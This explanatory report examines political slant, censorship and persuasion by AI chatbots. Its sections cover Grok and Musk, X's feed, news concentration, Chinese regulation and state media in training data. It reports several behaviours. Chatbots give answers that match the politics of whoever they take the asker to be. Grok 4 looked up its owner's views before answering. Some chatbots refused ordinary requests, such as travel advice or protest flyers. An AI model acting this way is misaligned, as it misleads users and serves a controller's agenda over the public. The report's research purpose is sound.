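Most leading developers say they want their chatbots to be politically neutral. According to Timoneda, OpenAI instructs its models not to have an agenda and tests them on about 500 questions, each in five versions with different slants. Anthropic tests whether Claude treats opposing positions evenly and publishes the score. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces xAI's system prompt for Grok 4, which let the chatbot disregard a user's demand for a partisan answer and look for a non-partisan one.

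Developers are most cautious about voting advice. Before the 2024 American election, OpenAI said it had told ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, even when asked. But Atkinson and Saproza (2026) report in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* that the models they tried usually did recommend someone when pressed. They call the developers' approach "soft censorship" because it discourages such answers without blocking them.

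Atkinson and Saproza also tested how good the advice was. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate change, and asked it to pick a party for each voter. They compared its picks with those of a formula that finds the party closest to the voter's views, giving more weight to the issues the voter cares about. Just under 70% of the picks matched. For a slim majority of voters, the party Gemini picked was closer to their views than the one they had voted for, and for just over 10% it was further away.

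However, Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and it hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Most voters could therefore be satisfied with such an adviser while it shifted the national result. Nothing in the test suggests that Google intended this, and the test covered only three issues, which leaves out much of what people vote on.

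By contrast, another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 98% of the time when Barmettler (2026) asked it in German how to vote in Swiss referendums (*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*). So even within one company, a user's chance of getting political advice can depend on the model and how they ask.

### Why audits of political slant disagree

Audits that give chatbots political questionnaires usually place them left of centre. Barmettler found the same when he put 67 questions from a Swiss voting guide to 66 models. But when eight leading models had to vote on 48 real referendums, they agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 and rejected progressive and conservative proposals about equally often, which looks more like a bias toward the status quo than like ideology.

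Real proposals have costs and details that questionnaires leave out, so a model's answers could favor a principle but oppose a law based on it. Some models may also have been trained on the results, since the votes took place between 2021 and 2026. GPT-5.4's answers matched the Swiss majority 97.9% of the time.

Chatbots' answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. The models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70–77% of them. That share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

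Törnberg and Schimmel then asked the models who was asking the plain questions. The models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic, and on the most partisan questions they reported that this person wanted the Democratic answer 75% of the time. An audit may therefore partly measure how chatbots treat academics. Anyone who asks a plain question still gets the lean, but we can infer little from it about what a conservative who has been chatting for half an hour will be told.

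Some audits find a tilt to the right. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), Damião, Almeida and colleagues asked search engines and chatbots neutral questions before the 2024 elections, such as whom to vote for, and counted which parties and issues came up. In Europe, search engines mentioned the radical right more than polls, past results or press coverage would predict, and chatbots' answers showed some evidence of the same. In the United States, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republicans, or 62% without the economy. The study counted mentions rather than praise, so its findings don't contradict the questionnaires.

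Timoneda tested whether a chatbot answers some people and not others, which most audits miss. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, a user revealed their views over several messages, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. The table gives the results for abortion, where 0 means it should always be illegal and 10 that it should always be legal. The last column shows how far the average answer varied between types of user.

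| System | Refused to take a position | Highest and lowest average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7% | 8.4 and 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 8.2 and 0.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 8.4 and 6.7 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 85% | 4.1 and 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 92% | moderate throughout |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | no answers |

Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. All six systems readily agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so they were able to take sides even though they held back on abortion. On climate change, most stuck to the scientific consensus whoever was asking, but Grok sided with sceptics in between a fifth and a third of its answers to them.

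An average score can hide both refusals and slanted answers. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of questions about abortion and gives strongly anti-abortion answers, scoring 1, to the rest. If an audit counts refusals as 5, the chatbot's average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, which looks moderate.

A chatbot that agrees with everyone gives its owner little political power, because it mostly repeats opinions users already hold. But one that agrees more with one side could shift an electorate. Grok, for example, agreed with conservatives about abortion but gave liberals answers near the middle of the scale. Users see only their own conversations, so they can't tell that someone else got a different answer.

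These results call for some caution because the systems other than GPT-5.5 answered so seldom that their averages rest on few conversations. The apps most people use may also behave differently, since Timoneda reached GPT-5.5, Claude and Grok through their developers' programming interfaces and ran the other three models locally.

### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, presented Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considered too "woke". Grok replies to people publicly on X, his social network, so changes to it are unusually easy to follow. Other companies may have intervened in their chatbots with less publicity.

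| Date | What Grok did | Immediate cause | Did xAI intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Avoided naming Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation | System prompt | xAI blamed an employee |
| May 2025 | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted | System prompt | xAI called the change unauthorised |
| July 2025 | Moved right on government and the economy | System prompt | It intended the instructions |
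| July 2025 | Looked up Musk's opinions before answering | The model's own reasoning | Probably not |
| Between February and July 2026 | Stopped agreeing with liberals about abortion | New version of the model | Unknown |

The explanations for the first two cases come largely from xAI. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the company attributed the February change to someone who had come from OpenAI and hadn't absorbed xAI's culture. After the May incident, xAI said in a statement reproduced by IT-Online that a modification that made Grok give a specific response on a political topic had violated its policies. The excuse is plausible, since neither change lasted, but outsiders couldn't check who had ordered them.

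The July changes to Grok's system prompt were deliberate. According to PolitiFact, Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media". xAI then instructed it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Soon afterwards, one user got the answer that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", with a citation to the conservative Heritage Foundation (Fortune, 2025).

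Musk sometimes succeeded in changing how Grok answered a specific question. After Grok told a user that misinformation and disinformation were the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". According to WUSF (2025), Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's political concerns.

The New York Times measured the broader effect by giving Grok 41 political questions under each of the system prompts xAI had used over time (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). This method shows what the instructions did without relying on anyone's memory of old answers. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left (FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025). Later changes brought Grok closer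 to neutral again (Digital Watch, *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*). An owner can therefore shift a chatbot's politics within days, but not always in the direction he wants.

Grok 4 also followed Musk's views, apparently without being told to. The software developer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Willison's *Grok* (2025) shows that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, then replied "Israel". Another user who tried the question got "Palestine" after Grok searched for its own earlier statements. In a similar test by the data scientist Jeremy Howard, 54 of the 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

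Willison found nothing about Musk in Grok 4's system prompt. He guessed that the model looked up Musk's opinion when a user asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation and instructed Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. xAI also said that a fix to the underlying model was coming, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025).

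This may have been an error, but it shows that an owner can influence a chatbot without giving it an order. While it lasted, Musk could have changed some of Grok's answers by posting on X, and no one at xAI would have had to agree.

The latest shift is the hardest to explain. Timoneda found that in February 2026 Grok 3 mostly refused to discuss abortion, but when pressed it agreed with both liberals and conservatives, and its answers to strong liberals scored 9.2. By July, Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives, but its answers to strong liberals scored between 3.9 and 4.7. With refusals counted as neutral, the overall average barely moved, from 5.1 to 4.7. The change fits Musk's stated aims, but it could also be a side effect of other training. Nobody can query Grok 3 any more, so Timoneda could make the comparison only because the earlier conversations had been saved.

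This research shows that an owner can change what a chatbot argues for, but none of it measured whether Grok's answers changed anyone's vote.

### What X's feed does to opinions

The evidence of political effects is better for X's feed, the list of posts a user sees on opening the app. In 2023 users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and a feed that an algorithm selected and ordered. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for about seven weeks, without the company's involvement.

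The table compares people who had used the chronological feed before the experiment and either stayed with it or switched to the algorithm.

| Outcome | Stayed | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Republican issues among top priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% |
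| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

On a combined measure of political opinions, the switch moved people to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. The chatbot that secretly argued about basic income for eight weeks had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, although the margins of error overlap. The feed had an advantage because people had come to read posts, so it could show them political ones without their raising the subject.

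Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people who start using the algorithm follow conservative activists and keep following them after switching it off. If so, a law that let users turn off the algorithm would do little for those the algorithm had already influenced. Their explanation would also help account for why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effect.

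This result can't be attributed to Musk's politics, because an algorithm that promotes whatever keeps people reading could produce the same tilt. The experiment took place after he bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and an earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, under different owners. The experiment also found no change in which party people identified with, so the effect on votes may have been very small. One of the researchers told PsyPost, in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, that the effects were small by conventional standards but had appeared after only seven weeks, whereas people have used such feeds for years.

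Musk has since announced that a lightweight version of Grok will replace X's recommendation algorithm, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). He has also invited users to submit "divisive facts" for Grok's training. If the same model answers people's questions and chooses what they read, one change to its training could affect both.

### A few suppliers and the sources they cite

According to Timoneda, OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million monthly users, although they count activity differently. These numbers don't measure either company's share of political attention, which Prat's index of media power depends on, because many people use both and many never ask about politics.

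Chatbots and AI search summaries also direct attention to news published by others. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, traced the owners of 9,761 news websites and measured how concentrated ownership was in 77 countries. The measure squares each owner's percentage of the traffic and adds up the squares. A country scores 10,000 if one owner has all the traffic and 1,000 if ten owners share it equally. In the 42 countries with the best data, the median score was 1,715, equivalent to 5.8 owners with equal traffic.

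AI systems' citations are concentrated among fewer owners than readers' visits are. The concentration of citations was 1.11 times that of traffic for Grok and 1.79 times for Gemini, and averaged 1.38 times across five systems. If readers followed the citations, a market with 5.8 equal owners would become as concentrated as one with about 4.2 (5.8 / 1.38).

For comparison, Carragher looked at Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner despite a challenge by twelve state attorneys general. The purchase raised American concentration by 9.9%, while concentration would rise by 33.3% if all search traffic followed the citations in Google's AI summaries. That assumption is extreme, since people click on only about one AI citation in twenty. AI answers also have room for just a few sources, so some concentration may be unavoidable.

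Different AI systems also tend to cite the same outlets. The correlation between two systems' rankings of outlets was typically 0.65, whereas popularity with readers alone would explain about 0.26. Someone who switches chatbots may therefore get fewer new sources than they expect, though Carragher found that using several systems still gives more variety than using one.

Common ownership seems to affect content as well. In *Who Owns the Online Media?*, Matter and Widmer (2026) compared thousands of news sites in ten Western countries. They scored how similar pairs of sites were in the events they covered, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with the same owner scored 0.42, and other pairs scored 0.04. When two sites came under one owner, their score rose by 0.33. Shared articles explain part of this, but the similarity in tone was about twice as strong for political events as for others, which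 suggests that owners also influence political coverage. Assistants that different companies build on one supplier's model may have even more in common than newspapers with one owner, because the same model writes all their answers.

### Who decides inside a company

It matters how many people in a firm have to agree before its chatbot takes a side. At Anthropic, two small groups divide control and public shareholders have almost no say, according to the company's filing to go public, which Fortune described in October 2026. A trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. A company of the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose this control once the number of them in that company has been below three for 90 days.

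At xAI, Musk could complain about a chatbot's answer and have it changed overnight. Anthropic's structure should make it harder for one person to use Claude for political campaigning, because trustees could replace directors who allowed it. But the trustees would first have to find out, and neither they nor shareholders normally review system prompts. The structure also gives Claude's users no vote. Even if it works as planned, about a dozen people might be able to decide what Claude argues for.

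Employees can check an owner's power, since whoever is asked to write a chatbot's instructions might refuse or tell a journalist. But they can also misuse their access. If xAI's account is right, a single employee could change what Grok said about politics on a network with hundreds of millions of users. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI then promised stricter reviews of changes, a round-the-clock monitoring team, and publication of Grok's system prompts. The reviews help protect the company against a rogue employee, but they don't protect the public from an owner who can approve his own changes.

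### Publication, company policy and law

Publishing system prompts makes some bias easier to find. The public could read the July 2025 instructions about the media as soon as they appeared. But when xAI later blamed an outburst of antisemitic posts on a particular line in the prompt, Willison noticed that the line was missing from the prompts it had published. Published prompts also don't reveal a slant that comes from training.

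OpenAI once treated persuasion as a danger that could stop it from releasing a model. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous abilities. It reasoned that the framework is for severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion doesn't meet the criteria. It said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

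These measures mainly target what customers do. They offer less protection if OpenAI itself is the controller, because the company writes the rules and decides whether it has broken them. A threshold measured in deaths and dollars is also poor at detecting a loss of political power, which might involve neither.

The European Union's AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. If Belmar's assistant gave accurate arguments for the port and played down those against it, a court could apply the ban only if it found that this was manipulative, impaired people's ability to decide, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm. Mild slant would probably escape the ban. Timoneda notes that the act's duties for general-purpose models concern transparency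 and systemic risk rather than political content. Media regulators have more experience with political influence, but Carragher points out that none of them holds AI systems to account.

### How much a firm could gain

There is a good case that firms have little to gain from political slant. Customers can leave, and a chatbot that annoys half the country is a worse product. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox News lost viewers because of its slant, and earlier research that Matter and Widmer discuss found that the slant of American newspapers mostly follows what readers want. Outsiders noticed within days of Grok's release that it was searching for Musk's opinions. Even secret persuasion had very little effect in the eight-week experiment, so lobbying might be a better way for a company to gain political influence.

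This is most convincing for obvious bias on famous issues. A company could keep its chatbot fair on abortion but slant it slightly on something that affects its profits, such as AI regulation, where few users know enough to notice. If it slanted answers only for receptive users, an audit that used the same questions for everyone could miss it. The effect per person would be small, but ordinary use of a product can shift opinions on current events even when people don't change parties, as X's feed has shown.

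No one has shown that a leading AI company has successfully used persuasive AI to concentrate political power. The clearest attempt to steer a chatbot's politics involved Grok, and it was clumsy, public and partly reversed. A more careful attempt would leave less evidence, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless controllers.

The commercial argument also assumes that the firm is free to choose. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, warn that even if platform owners behave responsibly, concentrating control in their hands makes them vulnerable to autocratic governments. Belmar might lose customers by keeping quiet about the dock strike, but it would lose its whole business if the government withdrew its licence.

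## Autocratic states: censorship, propaganda and influence abroad

A government that can withdraw a company's licence can also decide what the company's chatbot tells people. An autocratic ruler has this power over every chatbot supplier in the country, and also controls the police, the courts and most of the media. Persuasive AI adds to the ruler's power only where these existing controls are insufficient.

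### Rule by fear and rule by managed information

*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) describes two ways of running a dictatorship. Stalin and Mao ruled largely by fear, killing or imprisoning huge numbers of people and making sure that everyone else knew. "Informational autocrats", such as Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, mainly try to convince people that they govern well. They hold elections and talk about the economy and public services. They still use some violence but hide it because it would damage their reputation for governing well.

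Rule by fear has become less common. Among dictators who lasted at least five years, 62% of those who took power in the 1980s were responsible for more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took power in the 2000s. Open violence is also risky. Guriev and Treisman cite 46 cases in which a government killed more than 25 people in response to an unarmed protest. The killings brought more people into the protests in 30% of these cases and led members of the security forces to defect in 17%.

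Guriev and Treisman's *A theory of informational autocracy* (2020) explains how an autocrat stays in power when most people can't observe whether he is competent. They judge him by their living standards, state propaganda and what a small, better-informed elite says in independent media. If they decide he is incompetent, they overthrow him. He can spend money on propaganda, censorship, police or buying the elite's silence, but that leaves less to spend on living standards.

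A chatbot could help or harm an informational autocrat. Surveys show that in many autocracies, highly educated people are more critical of the government than others and more aware of censorship. An honest chatbot could tell a farmer what only the elite had understood, such as why food prices have doubled. If the ruler controlled the chatbot, it could instead blame foreign speculators and answer the farmer's objections, which television can't do. So he has a reason to control chatbots even if he never plans to campaign with them.

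### When persuasion replaces force

The fall in killings suggests that persuasion can replace force. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Gitmez and Sonin, 2023) argues that persuasion and force also make each other more effective. In the model, state media always praise a good ruler and sometimes praise a bad one. Citizens know how often the media lie and adjust their beliefs correctly, so more frequent lying makes the praise less convincing.

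A simplified version shows how repression changes this. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 30% chance that the ruler is good, and will support him only if they think the chance is at least 60%. If the media praise a bad ruler with probability β, the chance that a ruler they praise is good is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7β).

Suppose people initially think there is a 30% chance that the ruler is good, and support him only if they think the chance is at least 60%. The media always praise a good ruler, and praise a bad one with probability β. The ruler wants β to be as high as possible while people who hear praise still think the chance is at least 60%, so he sets it at about 0.29. The media then praise him, and people support him, 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.29 = 50% of the time. If he punishes opponents, so that people support him when they think the chance is at least 40%, he can raise β to 0.64 and get support 75%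 of the time. If harsher punishments lower the threshold to 30%, people support him whatever the media report, and he no longer needs to persuade anyone.

Persuasion is most likely to replace force when a ruler is fairly popular and open violence would damage his reputation. It supplements force when he is less popular but still needs some willing support. Russia seems to have moved from the first situation towards the second. After invading Ukraine in 2022, the government closed independent media and imposed long prison sentences on opponents. Gitmez and Sonin describe this as an increase in both propaganda and repression. Guriev, writing for Project Syndicate, thinks Putin stopped ruling mainly by manipulating information and returned to ruling by fear.

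Gitmez and Sonin also find that a ruler gains nothing by sending different messages to different citizens, which suggests that tailored AI propaganda might add little. The British survey experiments likewise found only a small benefit from personalisation. But Gitmez and Sonin assume that citizens reason correctly, so their model doesn't cover what an AI could gain by exploiting citizens' mistakes.

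### China's rules for AI suppliers

China has the most developed system for controlling what chatbots say about politics. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, endangers national security or harms the nation's image.

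According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), a private firm must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launching a service that could influence public opinion. It must also use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain the model if necessary. The regulator checks how models answer politically sensitive questions. During a 2025 campaign, it reported that one firm had stopped using questionable data and that others had improved their political filters. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia.

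The state therefore controls training data and post-training as well as the finished product, but it leaves most of the censoring to the firms. Firms have a reason to be overcautious, because blocking too much only annoys customers, while blocking too little risks punishment. For example, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, and they suspect the cause was a nearby inscription that praises Mao.

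Having many suppliers does little to protect people when the state can give orders to every supplier, though it does give the regulator more models to inspect. China has also blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, which makes it harder for people there to compare answers.

### Audits of Chinese models

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question up to 100 times. The questions covered protests, dissidents and other subjects the government has censored, along with 30 less sensitive topics. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused at most 3% of the time.

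Some answers were false or left out the main point. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models tested. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, a dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A false answer can be more effective censorship than a refusal, because someone who has never heard of Liu has no reason to look further.

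Chinese models might differ because they learn from Chinese text, much of it already censored. To test this, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. The models refused less often, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages. The gap between Chinese and American models was also much smaller on less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't fully explain it. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. That is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM also came from a university, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved a causal link.

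The audit accessed the models through programming interfaces, so it may understate the censorship that ordinary users meet. In manual tests, some apps ended and deleted entire conversations. The audit measured missing and false information, not persuasion. It is strong evidence that a state can make private suppliers censor their chatbots, but it doesn't show that those chatbots persuade people to support the government.

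### Surveillance and unrest

The best evidence that AI helps an autocracy stay in power concerns surveillance. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) linked records of local unrest in China to police purchases of facial-recognition AI. The data included 9,267 incidents of unrest and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog. Local police bought more of the technology after unrest.

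To test whether facial-recognition AI reduced unrest, Beraja and colleagues used the weather as a natural experiment, since it affects the likelihood of protest but not police budgets. Weather that usually encourages protest led to less unrest where the police had already acquired more facial-recognition AI. AI bought by other parts of government made no such difference. The firms that won these contracts went on to produce more software for both the state and private customers. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's stability.

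AI also saves labour. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants, roughly one for every 60 of the country's 16 million people. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, warns that a state could instead assign an AI agent to every citizen. Propaganda takes staff too. Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* cites an estimate that people paid by the Chinese Communist Party write about 500 million social media posts, or 0.5% of China's total. A language model could write these at very little cost, though cheaper posts aren't necessarily more persuasive.

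Surveillance could make persuasion more useful by showing whom to persuade. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that dissidents are so rare that even an accurate system mostly flags innocent people. If ten people in a million are real threats and the system is 99% accurate, it will find about ten threats and wrongly flag about 10,000 other people. Arresting everyone flagged would cause a lot of resentment. A ruler could instead have a chatbot talk to them, which would cost almost nothing and upset few of them if they didn't notice.

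### State media in models built elsewhere

A state can also influence chatbots it doesn't control, because their suppliers train them on text from the internet. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of training text for passages from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had reached the collection through copies on other sites.

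To test the effect of such text, they further trained a small open-weight model, Llama 2 13B, on 6,400 scripted articles. When asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, the retrained model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. Training on other state-controlled news on similar topics had a weaker effect. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model described China as a democracy, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

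Outsiders can't retrain commercial models from scratch, so Waight and colleagues compared the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 69% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their own borders, answers in the local language also tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Newer models show the same pattern.

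People who write in Chinese may also be more favourable to China for reasons other than state control, and the comparison between languages can't rule this out. The percentages also don't show how large the differences were, since an answer counts as more favourable even if the difference is slight. Still, the training experiment makes it likely that state media are part of the cause.

The Chinese government doesn't control Claude or GPT-4o, because Anthropic and OpenAI can correct the slant in post-training. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional. But state media are free to read, while many independent newspapers charge, so a government that wanted to influence foreign models would have an advantage.

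American models sometimes apply other countries' censorship as well. In tests run from Australia, Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, asked ten models to write political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech, such as China and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of requests about freer countries (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so suppliers can avoid the problem.

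### Covert operations abroad

States also use language models deliberately to influence foreigners. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert operations, including two from Russia and one from China, that used its models for tasks such as writing comments and translating articles. It rated none of them above 2 on a six-step scale of reach, which means that they posted on several platforms but real communities didn't pick up their material. Before that year's election, American intelligence officials said AI was speeding up foreign influence campaigns but had not yet revolutionised them.

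Lack of skill at writing persuasive propaganda doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to influence abroad. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, showed Americans articles based on real foreign propaganda. About 24% of people who read nothing agreed with the articles' claims, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read versions by GPT-3, a model from 2020. But the researchers gave participants the articles, so the experiment didn't test whether propaganda can reach an audience. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* lists the difficulty of doing so among the reasons AI had less effect on the 2024 elections than many people feared.

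OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, so its reports miss operations that run open-weight models elsewhere. In 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University wrote about leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The documents describe AI personas that adapt to the people they talk to, campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. If the system works as described, it could hold the kind of conversations that persuade people in experiments. But a company's account of its own product is weak evidence that it works, and Taiwan's voters elected Lai Ching-te in 2024 although Beijing strongly opposed him.

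Other operations target chatbots instead of people. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers, and many researchers suspect it writes for AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about false stories the network had spread, and they repeated the stories 33% of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, found a rate of 5%. In their tests, chatbots cited the network mostly on subjects that better sources hadn't covered. The two studies used different questions, and neither shows how often ordinary users ask about such stories.

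All these operations compete with messages that the state can't censor. The influence of state media on training data may outlast any covert campaign, because people consult chatbots voluntarily and don't know where the answers come from.

### Is an autocratic state the most dangerous controller?

An autocratic state has several advantages within its own borders that no firm can match. It can silence rivals and block foreign chatbots. *A Price Theory of Propaganda* presents a model in which a politician with a monopoly on power uses more propaganda than competing politicians do, partly because nobody else can free-ride on it. The state can also make people listen, for example by putting an AI tutor in every school. It can learn from surveillance what people believe, and it doesn't risk losing an election if its first attempts go badly.

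Compulsory exposure may be the most important of these advantages, because it could solve the problem of persuasion that fades. Suppose a monthly lesson with an AI tutor moves students' opinions by 10 points, and 40% of any shift survives until the next lesson. After two lessons the total shift is 10 + 4 = 14 points, and after many it approaches

10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points

right after each lesson, and 6.7 points just before the next. This assumes that the effects of lessons add up and that students never get bored, which nobody has tested. A firm would have trouble getting customers to sit through even the second lesson.

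But students and adults may not trust the tutor. In an American experiment, warning people that a chatbot favoured the other party cut its persuasive effect by about a quarter, and citizens of an autocracy already know that the state controls theirs. German radio propaganda backfired in some towns. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) reject the common assumption that AI simply favours autocracies in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*. Diversity may also limit propaganda. *Propaganda and Repression in Diverse Societies* (Gitmez, Molavi and Sonin, 2025) finds that propaganda works less well where people differ more, so the regime has to rely more on repression.

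A ruler also depends on the engineers who build and run his AI. He can imprison them, but he can't easily check their work, and they could make a model loyal to someone else. He may therefore want to keep them content. Beraja and colleagues note that Chinese authorities detained Jack Ma, founder of the technology company Alibaba, for months. They suggest that a regime in need of AI may treat its innovators better, because it would suffer if they stopped innovating. In that case, a few engineers and company leaders might gain some power at the ruler's expense, but the public would not.

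The best reason to call autocratic states the most dangerous controllers is that AI could make their existing power harder to remove. But there is much better evidence that states can censor chatbots than that they can use chatbots to persuade people.

### What the ruler doesn't know

Controlling information can also mislead the ruler. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, in *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression*, show that censorship makes propaganda more effective but also blocks information that the government needs to decide when to use force. Frightened citizens hide their discontent, so the ruler may crack down when there is no threat or do nothing when there is one. Guriev blames a lack of critical feedback for Putin's mistaken belief in 2022 that he would win quickly in Ukraine.

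A popular chatbot might solve this problem, because people tell chatbots things they would never tell an official. The ruler could read millions of conversations and learn which complaints were spreading. But this works only while people believe their conversations are private. Once a few are punished for what they typed, the rest will start to write what they think the police want to read.

Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how local officials in China also distort information, hiding problems when their superiors want stability and exaggerating threats when their superiors want vigilance. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly used a Covid health app to mark bank customers as infection risks so that they couldn't travel to a protest. Anyone in Beijing who relied on the app's data would have seen a health problem instead of angry savers.

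AI could make this worse if the ruler gets advice from models trained on censored text. Suppose a minister asks Belmar's assistant whether the port is running well. The government has ordered Belmar to stop the assistant from mentioning the dock strike, so its answer to the minister leaves the strike out too. He could keep an uncensored version for himself, but it would still have been trained on newspapers that never mentioned the strike.

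Rulers have found ways to learn, at least partly, how unpopular they are. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator’s dilemma?*, argue that elections with some real competition can reveal this without removing the ruler. He then knows when he needs force, so such elections can lead to more repression. A ruler who used AI to win these elections by a landslide would lose this information, because he could no longer tell how much of his support his chatbots had produced.

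### Democracies that slide towards autocracy

Persuasive AI may be most useful to a leader who has begun to control the media but still has to win elections. It may help him less in a healthy democracy, where his rivals can answer him, or in a full autocracy, where he can rig the count. Many autocrats start out between the two. Guriev and Treisman report that 14% of the long-serving dictators who took office in the 1970s came to power through an election, compared with 56% of those who took office in the 2000s. They add that the border between a weak democracy and an informational autocracy is blurred.

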